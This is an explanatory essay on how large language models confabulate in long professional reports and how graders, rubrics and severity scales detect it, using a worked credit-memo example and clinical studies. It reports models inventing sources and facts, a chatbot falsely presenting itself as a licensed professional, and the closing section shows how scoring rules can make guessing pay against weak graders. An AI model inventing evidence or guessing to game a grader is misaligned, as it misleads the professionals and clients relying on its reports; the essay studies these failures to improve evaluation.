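# Confabulation in Long AI-Written Professional Reports, and How Graders Detect It

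## What counts as confabulation in a report

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, using patterns learned from an enormous body of text. Doctors use these models to draft clinical notes, lawyers to draft briefs, and consultants and analysts to draft reports and memos. Most sentences in these drafts restate something from the papers the user supplied or from the model's training, but some have no basis in either. A draft may cite a court case that never happened or give a figure that isn't in any ledger, and the invented sentence looks just like the ones around it.

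For professional documents, confabulation (more often called hallucination) is best defined broadly, as a statement presented as fact that the model invented or that nothing available to it supports. Researchers and standards bodies disagree about nearly every part of this definition. The choice of definition matters because a grader (the person or model that scores a report) will flag sentences under one that would pass under another.

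### How the definitions differ

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the best-known official definition of confabulation in July 2024, in the voluntary Generative AI Profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. A longer passage extends the term to output that diverges from the prompt or other input, output that contradicts what the model generated earlier in the same context, and invented logic or citations that purport to justify an answer. Unlike the short definition, the longer one does not, on a plain reading, require falsehood, so a true sentence that departs from a patient's record supplied as input would seem to qualify. NIST treats confabulation as a natural result of how the models work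 and considers it especially relevant to long answers to open-ended prompts and to fields that need expert knowledge, and professional reports usually fit both descriptions.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation much more narrowly, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices). In the paper's example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given the same instructions each time, it sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic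 failures of reasoning. This suits the paper's aim of catching errors by asking a question several times and measuring how much the answers vary in meaning (semantic entropy). Other papers have adopted this usage. For example, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also ties the word to answers that conflict across repeated runs.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) nearly reverse this definition. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in many equivalent wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If none does, but the model admits uncertainty somewhere, they count the case as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination. They call the error a confabulation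 only if every answer is wrong and confident. By that test the sotorasib error is an illusion, since the right answer does turn up, whereas for Farquhar and colleagues it is the textbook confabulation. A model that gives a different wrong answer every time would satisfy both definitions. The label also depends on how many rephrasings are tried. Extra ones can turn a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse, although the labels stabilize at about ten.

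The confusion is widespread. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

Definitions that depend on running the model repeatedly are hard to apply to a finished report. A partner who signs off a memo, or a doctor who reads a transfer note, has only the document and perhaps its sources.

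*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) sorted errors in news summaries by comparing the summaries with the original articles. It called an error intrinsic when the summary misrepresented material in the article, and extrinsic when the summary added something that a reader could not infer from the article. Later surveys distinguish the two more sharply, defining intrinsic errors as those that contradict the source and extrinsic errors as those that go beyond it. An extrinsic addition may well be accurate, as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out.

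The meanings of these labels have also changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, through summarisation, to its present loose use for any factual error. HalluLens, a set of tests for language models, redefines an extrinsic error as one that the model's expected training knowledge does not support, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also ties "extrinsic" to training data. If a memo includes a true fact that the model learned in training but that the client's file does not contain, that fact is an extrinsic hallucination in the 2020 sense but not a hallucination in the HalluLens sense.

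A claim is contradicted if the permitted sources show it to be false, and unsupported if they give no evidence for it, whether or not it is true.

### The quarrel over the word

The case for "confabulation" comes mostly from medicine. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experiences. Patients who confabulate produce false details without recognising them as false and without meaning to deceive, and Smith and colleagues think this is a closer match. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree, with reservations. They think "hallucination" fits speech-recognition software better, since it sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. They also think patients and language models are alike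 only in observable behaviour, because a model has no memory of events and no awareness. And they would not apply "confabulation" to a model that repeats an error from its training data, because that model is only misinformed.

Others want neither term. In *ChatGPT* (2023), Emsley, writing as editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, prefers "fabrications and falsifications". In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, 40.46% of researchers favoured "fabrication". NIST reports that some commenters object to both "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they attribute human characteristics to software. The same objection seems to apply to "confabulation", which is the name of a human memory disorder. Smith and colleagues concede this risk, and also that fewer people understand the word. Another drawback is that it has two nearly opposite technical meanings.

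All of these terms have drawbacks, but "confabulation" at least doesn't imply perception or deceit. Many of the studies relevant to professional reports use "hallucination" for the same thing, and readers can learn more from how those studies define the term than from which term they use.

### Support and truth

Much of the disagreement comes from merging the question of whether the source supports a claim with the question of whether the claim is true. The answers can combine in four ways, and the material of Maynez and colleagues includes examples of three. One article in that material reported that Zac Goldsmith had won a party primary for the London mayoral election.

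- Supported and true: Goldsmith won 70% of the 9,227 votes cast. The article gives both figures.
- Unsupported and true: the election was that of 2016. The article never mentions the year, yet both a journalist and a model put it in their summaries, correctly.
- Unsupported and false: a Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin took part. A model produced the name, and no such MP existed.
- Supported and false: Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives this sentence as its source. An answer that repeats the address is faithful to the source and wrong about the world.

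If the model in the Holmes case instead replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the reply contradicts the model's source but is true. A specialist in summarisation might call that reply a hallucination, while a specialist in general question answering would not. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who grades such output must first decide what counts as the reference, which parts of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. They also want a third verdict, "unknown", besides true and false, for claims that the reference cannot settle.

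Claims that are supported but false are a common danger in professional work. If a model accurately copies a wrong figure from a client's ledger into a memo, the memo is wrong, but the model has not confabulated. Claims that are true but unsupported are more disputed. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) acknowledges that such additions could improve summaries, and Maynez and colleagues argue for accepting them when they are accurate and improve the result, though they also report that the field had reached no consensus. Accepting them seems right for a news summary. Credit memos and discharge notes are different because the reader may need to trace each figure to a document, and a true statement with no source is almost as unhelpful for that purpose as a false one.

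### One memo, six statements

An invented case illustrates these categories. A bank gives a model a company's file and asks for a short credit memo. The file contains three facts. Revenue rose from $40m to $46m over the year. The company lost 8% of its customers. Its interest cover (operating profit divided by the interest due on its debt) is 3.1, and its loan agreement sets a minimum of 3.0. If cover falls below the minimum, the company is in breach, and under many such agreements the lender can then demand repayment. The model's memo contains six statements.

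| Statement in the memo | What the file shows | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Revenue rose 15% | $40m to $46m | Supported |
| (2) Customer loss was 9% | 8% | Contradicted claim |
| (3) Price rises drove the growth | Nothing about prices | Unsupported claim, at best an unstated inference |
| (4) A 2025 industry survey puts normal customer loss at 5% | No survey, and none exists | Invented evidence |
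| (5) In the author's judgement growth may slow | Nothing about the future | Opinion, marked as opinion |
| (6) Interest cover is 3.1 | 3.1, against a minimum of 3.0 | Supported, but with missing interpretation |

The 15% figure does not appear in the file, but it is still supported because $6m is 15% of $40m. Maynez and colleagues likewise did not count paraphrases, or information that a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations.

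Statement (2) is the simplest error. The model may have garbled the number or produced a typical one, but either way the bank has a wrong figure in its memo and a file that proves it wrong. Nothing available to the model supported 9%, so the statement is a confabulation as well as a contradicted claim.

Statement (3) is harder to judge because it could easily be true. A company that loses 8% of its customers and still sells more may have raised its prices, won new customers, or sold more to the ones who stayed. The file does not show which explanation is right, but the memo presents one of them as established fact. At best, (3) is an unstated inference, which is a conclusion drawn from the source but written as if the source had stated it. Even that may be too generous, since the model could have produced the phrase only because price rises and growth so often occur together in business writing.

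The survey in statement (4) is confabulation in any ordinary sense. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reserves the word "fabrication" for the creation of a source, document or piece of data that does not exist, and adds that this requires no human-like intent to deceive. The invented survey is worse than the wrong number in (2), partly because checking the file alone can't expose it. A real survey would also be missing from the file, so someone has to search for it elsewhere. The invented survey also changes how readers interpret a correct figure, since 8% looks poor beside a norm of 5%. The survey would still be an invention even if 5% happened to be the true norm.

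Statement (5) makes no claim that could be checked against the file. Liu and colleagues insist that a grader must not treat "X is likely true" as "X is true", and they would count a vague forecast only if it came with something testable, such as a probability of 70%. NIST, borrowing from a 2022 White House document, treats the separation of fact from "fiction, opinion, and inference" as a mark of trustworthy information. A grader may fairly complain that (5) is thin because it gives no reasons, but that is a different fault from invention.

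Statement (6) is true and fully supported by the file, but the memo leaves the reader to notice what the bank most needs to know, that 3.1 is barely above the minimum of 3.0. With interest unchanged, a fall in operating profit of little more than 3% would bring the company down to that minimum. The memo gives a fact without explaining what it means for the decision at hand, which is missing interpretation. If the memo had left out the interest cover altogether, that would be an omission, a fact in the source that the report should have recorded but did not.

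The way an editor would repair (6) shows that it is not a confabulation. An editor can repair (2), (3) and (4) by correcting a statement, deleting it or finding evidence for it, but can repair (6) only by adding a sentence. A grader who marks (6) down as an invention therefore misidentifies the memo's fault, and a writer who follows that judgment may cut the one correct figure that the bank needed.

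### Whether an unstated inference is confabulation

The sentence that would repair (6) is an inference. The file contains 3.1 and 3.0, but not the words "barely above the minimum". A rule that a report may include only what its source states would forbid the sentence the memo lacks, so it matters whether inferences count as confabulation.

*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as information that a listener could not verify in the call audio. In these calls, a doctor at a small hospital phones a cardiologist at a larger one to arrange a transfer for a patient with a suspected major heart attack that the small hospital cannot treat. The doctors who later receive the patient rarely hear the call. Wrenn and colleagues used software to transcribe 31 calls and OpenAI's GPT-4o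 to summarise them. Seven resident physicians listened to the recordings and rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including freedom from hallucination, with two residents assigned to each call.

"Hallucination free" shared the lowest average score, 4.4 out of 5, and the raters' comments help explain why. Some complaints were about plain errors. Several times, the referring doctor said a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the summary recorded it as given. But often the raters objected to inferences. The model had judged whether a patient's circulation was stable from the vital signs, or from a description of the patient as pale or sweating. In another case, the call mentioned an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis, and the summary added a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver failure), which nobody on the call had mentioned.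 The raters labelled these inferences as hallucinations because they were not in the calls, but did not report them as inaccurate. Wrenn and colleagues therefore treat their hallucination score as a worst case and suggest that future studies rate fabrication and valid inference separately.

The raters were following their instructions, and there are good reasons for the strict view behind them. A doctor who reads "hepatic encephalopathy" in a summary will assume that a colleague made the diagnosis. If a program made it, nobody has yet considered the other causes of confusion in a patient with cirrhosis. Wrenn and colleagues raise a related worry about vital signs. A summary that gives only a category, without the readings, can pass on a misclassification that the receiving doctor cannot detect. The strict rule also spares graders from deciding which inferences are good, a task that takes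 expertise and time.

But professionals infer all the time, and their readers pay them for it, so the strict rule would also count much human writing as confabulation. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check 500 one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles, and 76.9% of them contained material that the annotators marked as hallucinated. In one type of case, a journalist wrote "President Obama" above an article that mentioned Obama and the office of president without connecting them. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, found something similar in cancer research. A panel of five language models marked 40.6% of the facts in human-written lay summaries as hallucinations, compared with 9.6% in scientific summaries written by models. Stenzl and colleagues attribute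 the gap mainly to context that the human writers added for lay readers, which is probably right. The comparison is rough, though, because the two groups of summaries covered different papers and the panel checked them only against titles and abstracts.

It does not follow that models deserve the latitude that journalists get. When Maynez and colleagues checked the models' unsupported additions against outside sources, over 90% turned out to be wrong. The systems were those of 2020, far weaker than today's, and a summary counted as factual only if all three annotators agreed, so the figure says little about current error rates. It does show that a writer's additions earn trust through a record of accuracy. (Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' own additions were true and did not check them.)

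Inferences also differ in how much room they leave for error. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly mentioned three fugitives. The article never used the number, but a reader can count them. The 15% in the memo and the remark that 3.1 is close to 3.0 are inferences of the same type. Judging a patient stable from given vital signs leaves a little more room for error, and inferring hepatic encephalopathy leaves more still. The claim that "price rises drove the growth" leaves the most, since the file contains almost no evidence for or against it.

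It seems most workable to count a conclusion as supported if the source leaves no serious room to doubt it, even if the source never states it. If other explanations remain open, the report should mark the conclusion as an inference and show its basis, as in "altered mental state with known cirrhosis, possibly hepatic encephalopathy". Unmarked, the conclusion is an unsupported claim that looks like a recorded fact. This standard is harder for graders to apply than the strict rule, and experts will sometimes disagree about how much doubt is serious.

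### How to read the agreement and error figures

The transfer-call study gives little support for the expectation that the strict rule, though harsh, makes grading consistent. The two residents gave identical scores in 62% of cases, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement two graders reached beyond chance by the most they could have reached beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. For example, two graders who each flag 10 claims out of 100 at random will agree on about 82, mostly because they both pass the same claims. If two graders who flag claims at that rate agree on 88, their kappa is only 0.33.

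Wrenn and colleagues report an average weighted kappa of 0.19 across all eight qualities, which they call slight agreement. The weighting gives partial credit for near misses. The value is low partly because about three quarters of all ratings were the top mark, and kappa can be low when nearly everyone gives the same score. In the study by Stenzl and colleagues, human experts reached 0.43 with one another when they judged whether individual facts were faithful to the source, and the panel of models reached at best 0.67 with the panel of experts.

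Two graders can agree and both be wrong. Checking their accuracy requires knowing which claims are sound. The false-alarm rate is the share of those sound claims that a grader wrongly flags. Even a low rate adds up in a long report. At 5%, a grader would wrongly flag ten claims in a report with 200 sound ones.

Paired discrimination suits graders who give a whole report a score instead of flagging sentences. A researcher takes a sound report, makes a copy with one planted error, and records how often the grader scores the sound version higher, with ties counting as half. A grader who always gives both versions the same score gets 0.5, which is chance, and one who always scores the sound version higher gets 1.

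## How grading instructions separate missing interpretation from invented facts

A grader can mark down the credit memo for the right fault only if the grading sheet has a place for that fault. Some sheets score invention and omission separately. Others award points for wanted content and subtract points for errors, and a newer type pairs a quality checklist with a separate check of claims against their sources. The wording of individual items matters as much as the overall design, since a sheet can have a line for "hallucination" and still deduct almost nothing for an invented survey.

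### Separate scores for invention and omission

PDQI-9, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, is a nine-item questionnaire for rating clinical notes. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of notes in the US Department of Veterans Affairs, gives the wording of two items, each scored from 1 to 5. An accurate note is "free of incorrect information", and a thorough one is "complete and documents all of the issues of importance to the patient". Another item, "synthesized", covers whether the note reflects its author's understanding of the patient's condition and ability to plan care.

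On a sheet like this, a memo that reports interest cover of 3.1 without interpreting it rightly loses marks for synthesis and keeps full marks for accuracy. Confabulation is harder to assign to an item. The accuracy item covers whether claims are true, so raters have no instructions for a claim that may be true but has no support, such as the memo's claim that price rises drove the growth.

Researchers who study AI scribes (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note) have added an item to cover this. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, 82 respondents rated notes on eight of the PDQI-9 items and on "free from hallucination" and "free from bias". The averages were close, at 3.6 out of 5 for accuracy, 3.5 for freedom from hallucination, 3.4 for thoroughness and 3.6 for synthesis. Neurology notes had the highest average on all ten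 items, though the differences in total score between specialties weren't statistically significant. The software may have done better in neurology, but the same pattern would appear if raters scored every item from one general impression of the note, which having separate items doesn't prevent.

Researchers have dropped the items closest to interpretation when a study made them hard to score. *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality* removed "synthesized" because its student raters could not answer it in the study's setup. The Veterans Affairs study kept that item but removed "useful" because the researchers found its wording ambiguous. Both decisions were reasonable, but the shortened forms penalize a note less for listing every fact without explaining any of them.

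Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, had language-model judges rate replies from mental-health chatbots on two ten-point scales, one for hallucination and one for omission. Their prompt defines hallucination to include anything that is "factually incorrect or cannot be verified" and anything that does not follow logically from the user's message or common knowledge. A sound inference therefore passes, but a claim the judge can't verify counts against the writer even if it is true. Omission includes missing caveats and missing "essential context", so the memo's failure to mention the covenant (the condition in the loan agreement that sets the 3.0 minimum) belongs on the omission scale.

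The hallucination scale's weakness is that its descriptions mostly measure how much of a reply is invented, with little regard to how much the invention matters. A score of 2 or 3 means "mostly accurate with minor unverifiable details", and 8 to 10 means "predominantly fabricated information". One chatbot introduced itself as a licensed mental health professional, and the judge gave the reply a 2 because the rest was mostly accurate. That score is defensible under the scale's wording. The scale would work even worse for long reports, since one invented survey among 200 sound statements is a tiny share of the text.

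The judges missed most hallucinations. Hussain and colleagues collected 4,418 replies labelled for hallucination, 87 of which contained a hallucination, and 3,368 labelled for omission, 124 of which contained an omission. Three annotators from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and caregivers, had to agree on each label, and a senior expert resolved disagreements.

| Judge | Hallucinations caught | Omissions caught | Share of omission flags that were right |
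|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 66.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 71.8% | 24.1% |
| o3 | 7.6% | 85.6% | 20.2% |

(The paper's text gives different omission figures for o3, with 100% of omissions caught and 18.6% of flags correct.) The last column shows that the judges caught many omissions partly by flagging them freely. GPT-4o-mini's figure there looks better mainly because its test sample appears to have been split evenly between sound and faulty replies. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal these problems. GPT-5 was right about hallucination in 93.6% of cases, but a judge that never flagged anything would have been right in about 98%.

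As a remedy, Hussain and colleagues propose asking the model many narrower questions, such as whether each named entity is real, and training a conventional classifier on the answers. They report an F1 score of 0.717 for hallucination and 0.637 for omission. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of errors caught) and runs from 0 to 1. On an evenly split sample, a grader that flags every reply has an F1 of 0.667, which is above the omission result. A classifier that used only simple text statistics, such as length and the number of hedging words, reached 0.661 for hallucination. The narrower questions probably help, since the classifier's accuracy on omissions was 64.5%, compared with 50% by chance, but the gain is modest.

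People also found the task hard. Hussain and colleagues kept only the 55 of 233 participants whose F1 was at least 0.2, and those 55 averaged 0.536. Licensed mental health providers scored 0.426 and members of the public 0.667. The definitions may be part of the problem, since trained professionals matched the reference labels less well than lay people did.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer set of labels. It checks clinical notes against consultation transcripts and classifies each discrepancy as a missing fact, an error, an unsupported statement or "hardened uncertainty", meaning that the speaker hedged and the note does not. In one consultation the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis. A grader who could only choose "true" or "false" would have to guess how to mark this,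 and one whose only error label was "hallucination" would give it the same label as an injury nobody mentioned.

Fox and colleagues had a language model apply these labels to 98 clinician-written notes that other researchers use as reference answers. The model found 1,733 discrepancies: 930 missing facts, 347 unsupported statements, 293 errors and 163 cases of hardened uncertainty. Because the model applied a strict rule and many of the notes were terse by design, the totals reflect the standard more than the quality of the doctors' work. Still, hardened uncertainty made up about one discrepancy in eleven, which is common enough to justify its own label.

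For each consultation, Fox and colleagues also wrote an answer sheet listing the facts the note must contain and the claims it must not. Every required fact needs a short supporting quotation from the transcript. An early version of the instructions sometimes forbade correct statements, so for recordings of real speech they limited the forbidden claims to those that would be clinically wrong under any reading, and explicitly allowed correct conversions of doses and units. The same rule would also allow the memo's 15% growth figure.

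### Points for content, penalties for errors

Many rubrics for long answers, including those of HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, break the task into small criteria worth different numbers of points. Some are positive, for content the answer should have, and some negative, for faults it should avoid. The score is

(points earned − penalties) ÷ total positive points available

Suppose a bank's rubric gives 5 points for stating revenue growth, 3 for reporting interest cover and 4 for explaining the covenant risk. The confabulating memo earns the points for the first two but not the third, so it scores 8/12, or 0.67. An honest memo with only the revenue and interest-cover statements gets the same score, because no criterion covers the first memo's wrong customer figure, guess about prices or invented survey. If the bank adds a 6-point penalty for an invented source, the confabulating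 memo falls to 2/12, or 0.17, and the honest one stays at 8/12.

The penalty applies only to the fault it names, so the memo still loses no points for its wrong customer loss figure of 9%. A broader criterion, such as "makes any claim that the file does not support", would catch the error, but the grader would then have to check every sentence of the report to score a single line on the sheet. Such a criterion also usually has a yes-or-no answer, so a report with ten unsupported claims loses no more points than a report with one. A claim that the grader can't verify falls outside the specific criteria and doesn't change the score.

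The size of the penalty also determines how much an invented fact counts against a memo relative to a missing explanation. A memo that invents the survey but explains the covenant risk well scores 6/12 with a penalty of 6, below the honest memo with the missing explanation. With a penalty of 3, it scores 9/12, above the honest memo. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, whether good analysis can make up for an invented source. For a document that a bank will rely on, it seems better to record inventions separately, or to fail the report for them, than to search for the right penalty.

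Checklists can also reward a report for covering a topic even when the content is wrong. In *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan and colleagues (2026) guard against this by extracting checklist items from the model's report and comparing each with the same item in a reference answer. A memo that gave interest cover as 4.1 would have the item but fail the comparison. The best of the 15 models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of only 33.4 out of 100, and they found that models could write something under each required heading but were "far from correct". Newer models have since scored higher. The comparison covers only what is on the checklist, so it would miss an invented survey, which has no counterpart in the reference answer.

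Measures that reward analysis can instead encourage invented explanations. *AnalysisBank* (2026) evaluates machine-written financial reports on five measures, including the analysis rate, which is the fraction of claims that contain insight or standard expert analysis, such as splitting a fall in revenue into volume and price components. A report that only recites figures scores low, so the analysis rate directly tests for missing interpretation. But it classifies claims by type, so it counts "price rises drove the growth" as analysis whether or not the source supports it. *AnalysisBank* reports that the model judge's labels agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. However, agreement that a claim is analytical doesn't show that the claim is sound, so a measure like this needs a separate factual check.

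### A quality checklist with a separate source check

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) grades reports from "deep research" systems, which search the web over many steps and then write a long cited document. It sets 50 tasks in 13 fields and assesses a report's quality separately from the support for its claims. For quality, a model judge scores the report from 1 to 10 on each of 101 items, which cover whether the required parts are present and how well they are done. The judge also receives a subject expert's list of specific things that an adequate report on that task should contain.

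The source check is a separate process. A model extracts the report's individual claims and sorts them into six types, A to F. Type A claims carry a citation. Types B and C carry none but depend on an earlier sentence that does, in the same paragraph or a previous one. Types D to F are structural, internal or otherwise impossible to verify. For each claim of types A to C, the set of sources to check is

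V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

where C(s) is the set of citations attached to the sentence s, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the earlier sentences that s depends on. The program then retrieves those sources and marks the claim as supported or not supported under a strict standard.

Han and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about solar cells. One sentence cites a source for laboratory efficiencies above 45%. The next sentence has no citation and attributes the improvement to layers of different semiconductors, so it inherits the first sentence's citation and the program checks it against that source. Later, the passage claims that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. This is the most suspicious claim in the passage, but it has no source and does not depend on a sentence that has one, so it is type F and the program does not test whether it is supported. It may still lower the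 report's score for evidence coverage.

The same thing could happen to the credit memo. If the model attached a false reference to its invented survey, the claim would be type A and would fail, but without a reference it could become type F and go untested. The sorting step is also imperfect. In the configuration Han and colleagues adopted, it separated checkable from uncheckable claims with an F1 of 79.0 out of 100, and the later test of support scored 87.25.

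Applying the various instructions to the memo gives the following results.

| Grading rules | Interest cover without its meaning | "Price rises drove the growth" | Invented survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQI-9 | Loses marks for synthesis | Loses marks for accuracy only if the rater thinks it false | Loses marks for accuracy if the rater discovers it |
| Hussain and colleagues | Omission scale | Hallucination scale, probably a low score | Hallucination scale, probably a low score |
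| Fox and colleagues | Missing fact, if the answer sheet lists the 3.0 minimum | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Points rubric above | Forgoes 4 points | No effect | Loses 6 points |
| Han and colleagues | Lower quality marks | Fails the source check if it inherits the file's citation | Fails if cited, may go untested if not |

Separate scores reveal differences that an average conceals. GPT-5.2, reasoning without web access, had the best mark of the 16 systems for analytical soundness, 6.21, but only 2.11 for the integrity of its information. WebThinker, a research system that searches the web, had 4.74 and 6.09. Their overall averages were almost the same, 5.89 and 5.98. A client who saw only the averages would not know that one report needed its facts checked and the other needed better reasoning. (The low integrity mark doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 invented much. A model that cannot search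 has few retrievable sources to offer, and the mark reflects that too.)

The 101 items did little by themselves to bring model judges closer to human experts. Han and colleagues compared five judges with experts on 45 reports. When the judges had only broad quality dimensions, their scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with the experts' scores, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding the detailed items left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.64, and adding expert guidance for each task raised it to 0.73. Agreement among the judges changed in a similar way. It makes sense that expert guidance would help, particularly with missing interpretation. A judge told only to reward "sound analysis" could miss that interest cover of 3.1 is dangerously close to a covenant minimum of 3.0, so it helps if a credit expert adds that "the memo should compare interest cover with the covenant minimum."

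*AnalystBench* (Pham, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also pairs expert-validated quality checklists with a test of groundedness, the degree to which the sources support a report's claims. Its 20 tasks come from real professional reports, and some require a model to process millions of words or word fragments. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored above 90% on the checklists for executive summaries but only 25% to 40% on tasks that required it to synthesise large amounts of material. Expert reviewers found that the reports were grounded and clearly separated facts from interpretation, but criticised their clarity, numerical precision and how far a reader could act on them. A low checklist score in this setting mostly reflects thin or incomplete work, and it would be wrong to treat it as evidence of confabulation.

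### How much an error matters

In a list of errors, a misspelt street name and a missed covenant each count as one error. Severity grades are meant to correct this, and Fox and colleagues publish their full scale. For each omission, invention or alteration in a clinical note, the grader asks how much it would matter to the patient or to the next clinician who reads the note. An error is critical if it could plausibly change what a clinician does, delay care or create a safety risk. It is supporting if it weakens the record but probably changes nothing that happens next, and peripheral if it has no plausible clinical consequence.

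Graders first ask whether a competent clinician might act differently because of the error, then whether it removes a safety net, such as a warning about when to return. If either is true, the error is critical. If neither is true, the error is supporting if it materially weakens the record and peripheral otherwise. A grader who is unsure between two grades chooses the lower. Graders must also judge the consequence of the error, "not the drama of the topic", so a forgotten drug allergy is critical even if it sounds dull.

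The order of tests is easy to apply to the memo. A lender who learned that interest cover was barely above the minimum might refuse the loan or change its terms, so the missing explanation is critical. The invented survey is probably critical too, because it makes the company's customer losses look abnormal. The difference between 8% and 9% is more likely supporting. Severity is therefore separate from the type of error, since a missing interpretation can matter more than a false number.

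Without written instructions, models disagree about severity. Fox and colleagues first had two successive models from one family grade the same 171 items without a rubric. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but they would have agreed on about 59% by chance, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.177. They disagreed in a consistent direction, with one model grading critical 37 of the 52 items that the other graded supporting. With the rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 items.

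The rubric can't explain the whole improvement, since the second test also used different graders and items. In a closer comparison, which used the original, harder design with matched items, agreement under the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56. That is still far above 0.177, so the rubric probably accounts for most of the gain. The rubric also made the grades harsher. On 472 items, one model family graded 64% critical with the rubric and 51% without it. Agreement can rise because both graders have moved toward the same severe grade. There is slight but encouraging outside evidence that the grades are right. A clinician with no part in the study graded 12 findings blind, matched the existing rubric grades on 9 and differed by one grade on the other 3.

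Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, apply severity to invention alone. They test models that turn photographs of handwritten Indian prescriptions into structured records, and they count fabrications in three tiers:

- Fabricated medications, meaning an invented drug or a wrong active ingredient for a real one, which "can directly harm a patient".
- Fabricated clinical values, such as a laboratory test that the doctor never ordered, which are "clinically misleading".
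- Fabricated administrative details, such as a made-up registration number for the doctor, which are "wrong, not dangerous".

They report a separate count for each tier in each run rather than one combined rate, so hundreds of correct addresses can't obscure an invented drug.

Prescriptions generally name only the brand, so the model has to supply the active ingredient from its own knowledge. A strict rule would count every such ingredient as a fabrication because the page doesn't support any of them. Somil and colleagues mark the model down only if the ingredient doesn't match a list of accepted answers prepared for that drug. This is sensible, but it only works for questions with known answers. If a file contains nothing about why a company's revenue grew, nobody can prepare such a list, so the grader has to check whether the report marked its explanation as a guess.

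### What the scoring rules reward

Scores also influence how models write, because developers use them to choose between models and can use them as rewards in training. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is the best strategy, and rubrics for reports can encourage guessing in the same way.

Suppose the bank's rubric gives 4 points for the correct reason for the revenue growth, but the file doesn't contain one. The model gets no points for saying that the reason is missing. If it also loses no points for a wrong reason, it should always guess. If a wrong reason loses 6 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 60% likely to be right, because at 60% the expected gain (4 × 0.6) equals the expected loss (6 × 0.4). If the rubric also gives 2 points for correctly stating that the file doesn't explain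 the growth, the guess has to be more than 80% likely to be right.

These figures assume that the grader always recognises a wrong reason. If the grader misses it, the model still gets the 4 points. With a penalty of 6, if the grader catches fewer than 40% of wrong reasons, guessing raises the expected score even for a model that is always wrong. If the grader caught only 15.4%, the rate at which GPT-5 caught hallucinations in the study by Hussain and colleagues, the penalty would have to be about 22 points to cancel that gain. A bigger penalty is a poor substitute for a grader who can find the error, and it makes an honest writer lose more points for each false alarm.

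Even scoring that charges for wrong answers can leave room for guesses. Somil and colleagues measure correctness with an F score, which in their scheme works out as

F = 2C ÷ (A + T)

where C is the total credit for correct fields, A is the number of fields the model filled in, and T is the number of fields that actually have a value on the prescription. One more guess adds 1 to A and, if it is right, 1 to C. It therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is greater than about half the current F. A model with an F of 0.8 gains from guesses that are more than 40% likely to be right, and a model with an F of 0.5 gains from guesses that are only 25% likely. The weaker model has more reason to guess, which is the reverse of what a pharmacist would want.

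Somil and colleagues partly counter this by scoring blanks according to what is on the page. Leaving a field blank counts as a miss if the field is hard to read but a human annotator could recover it. If the field is absent, leaving it blank is correct and filling it in is a fabrication. The measure for hard fields counts attempts, whether right or wrong, so readers have to consider it together with the correctness score.

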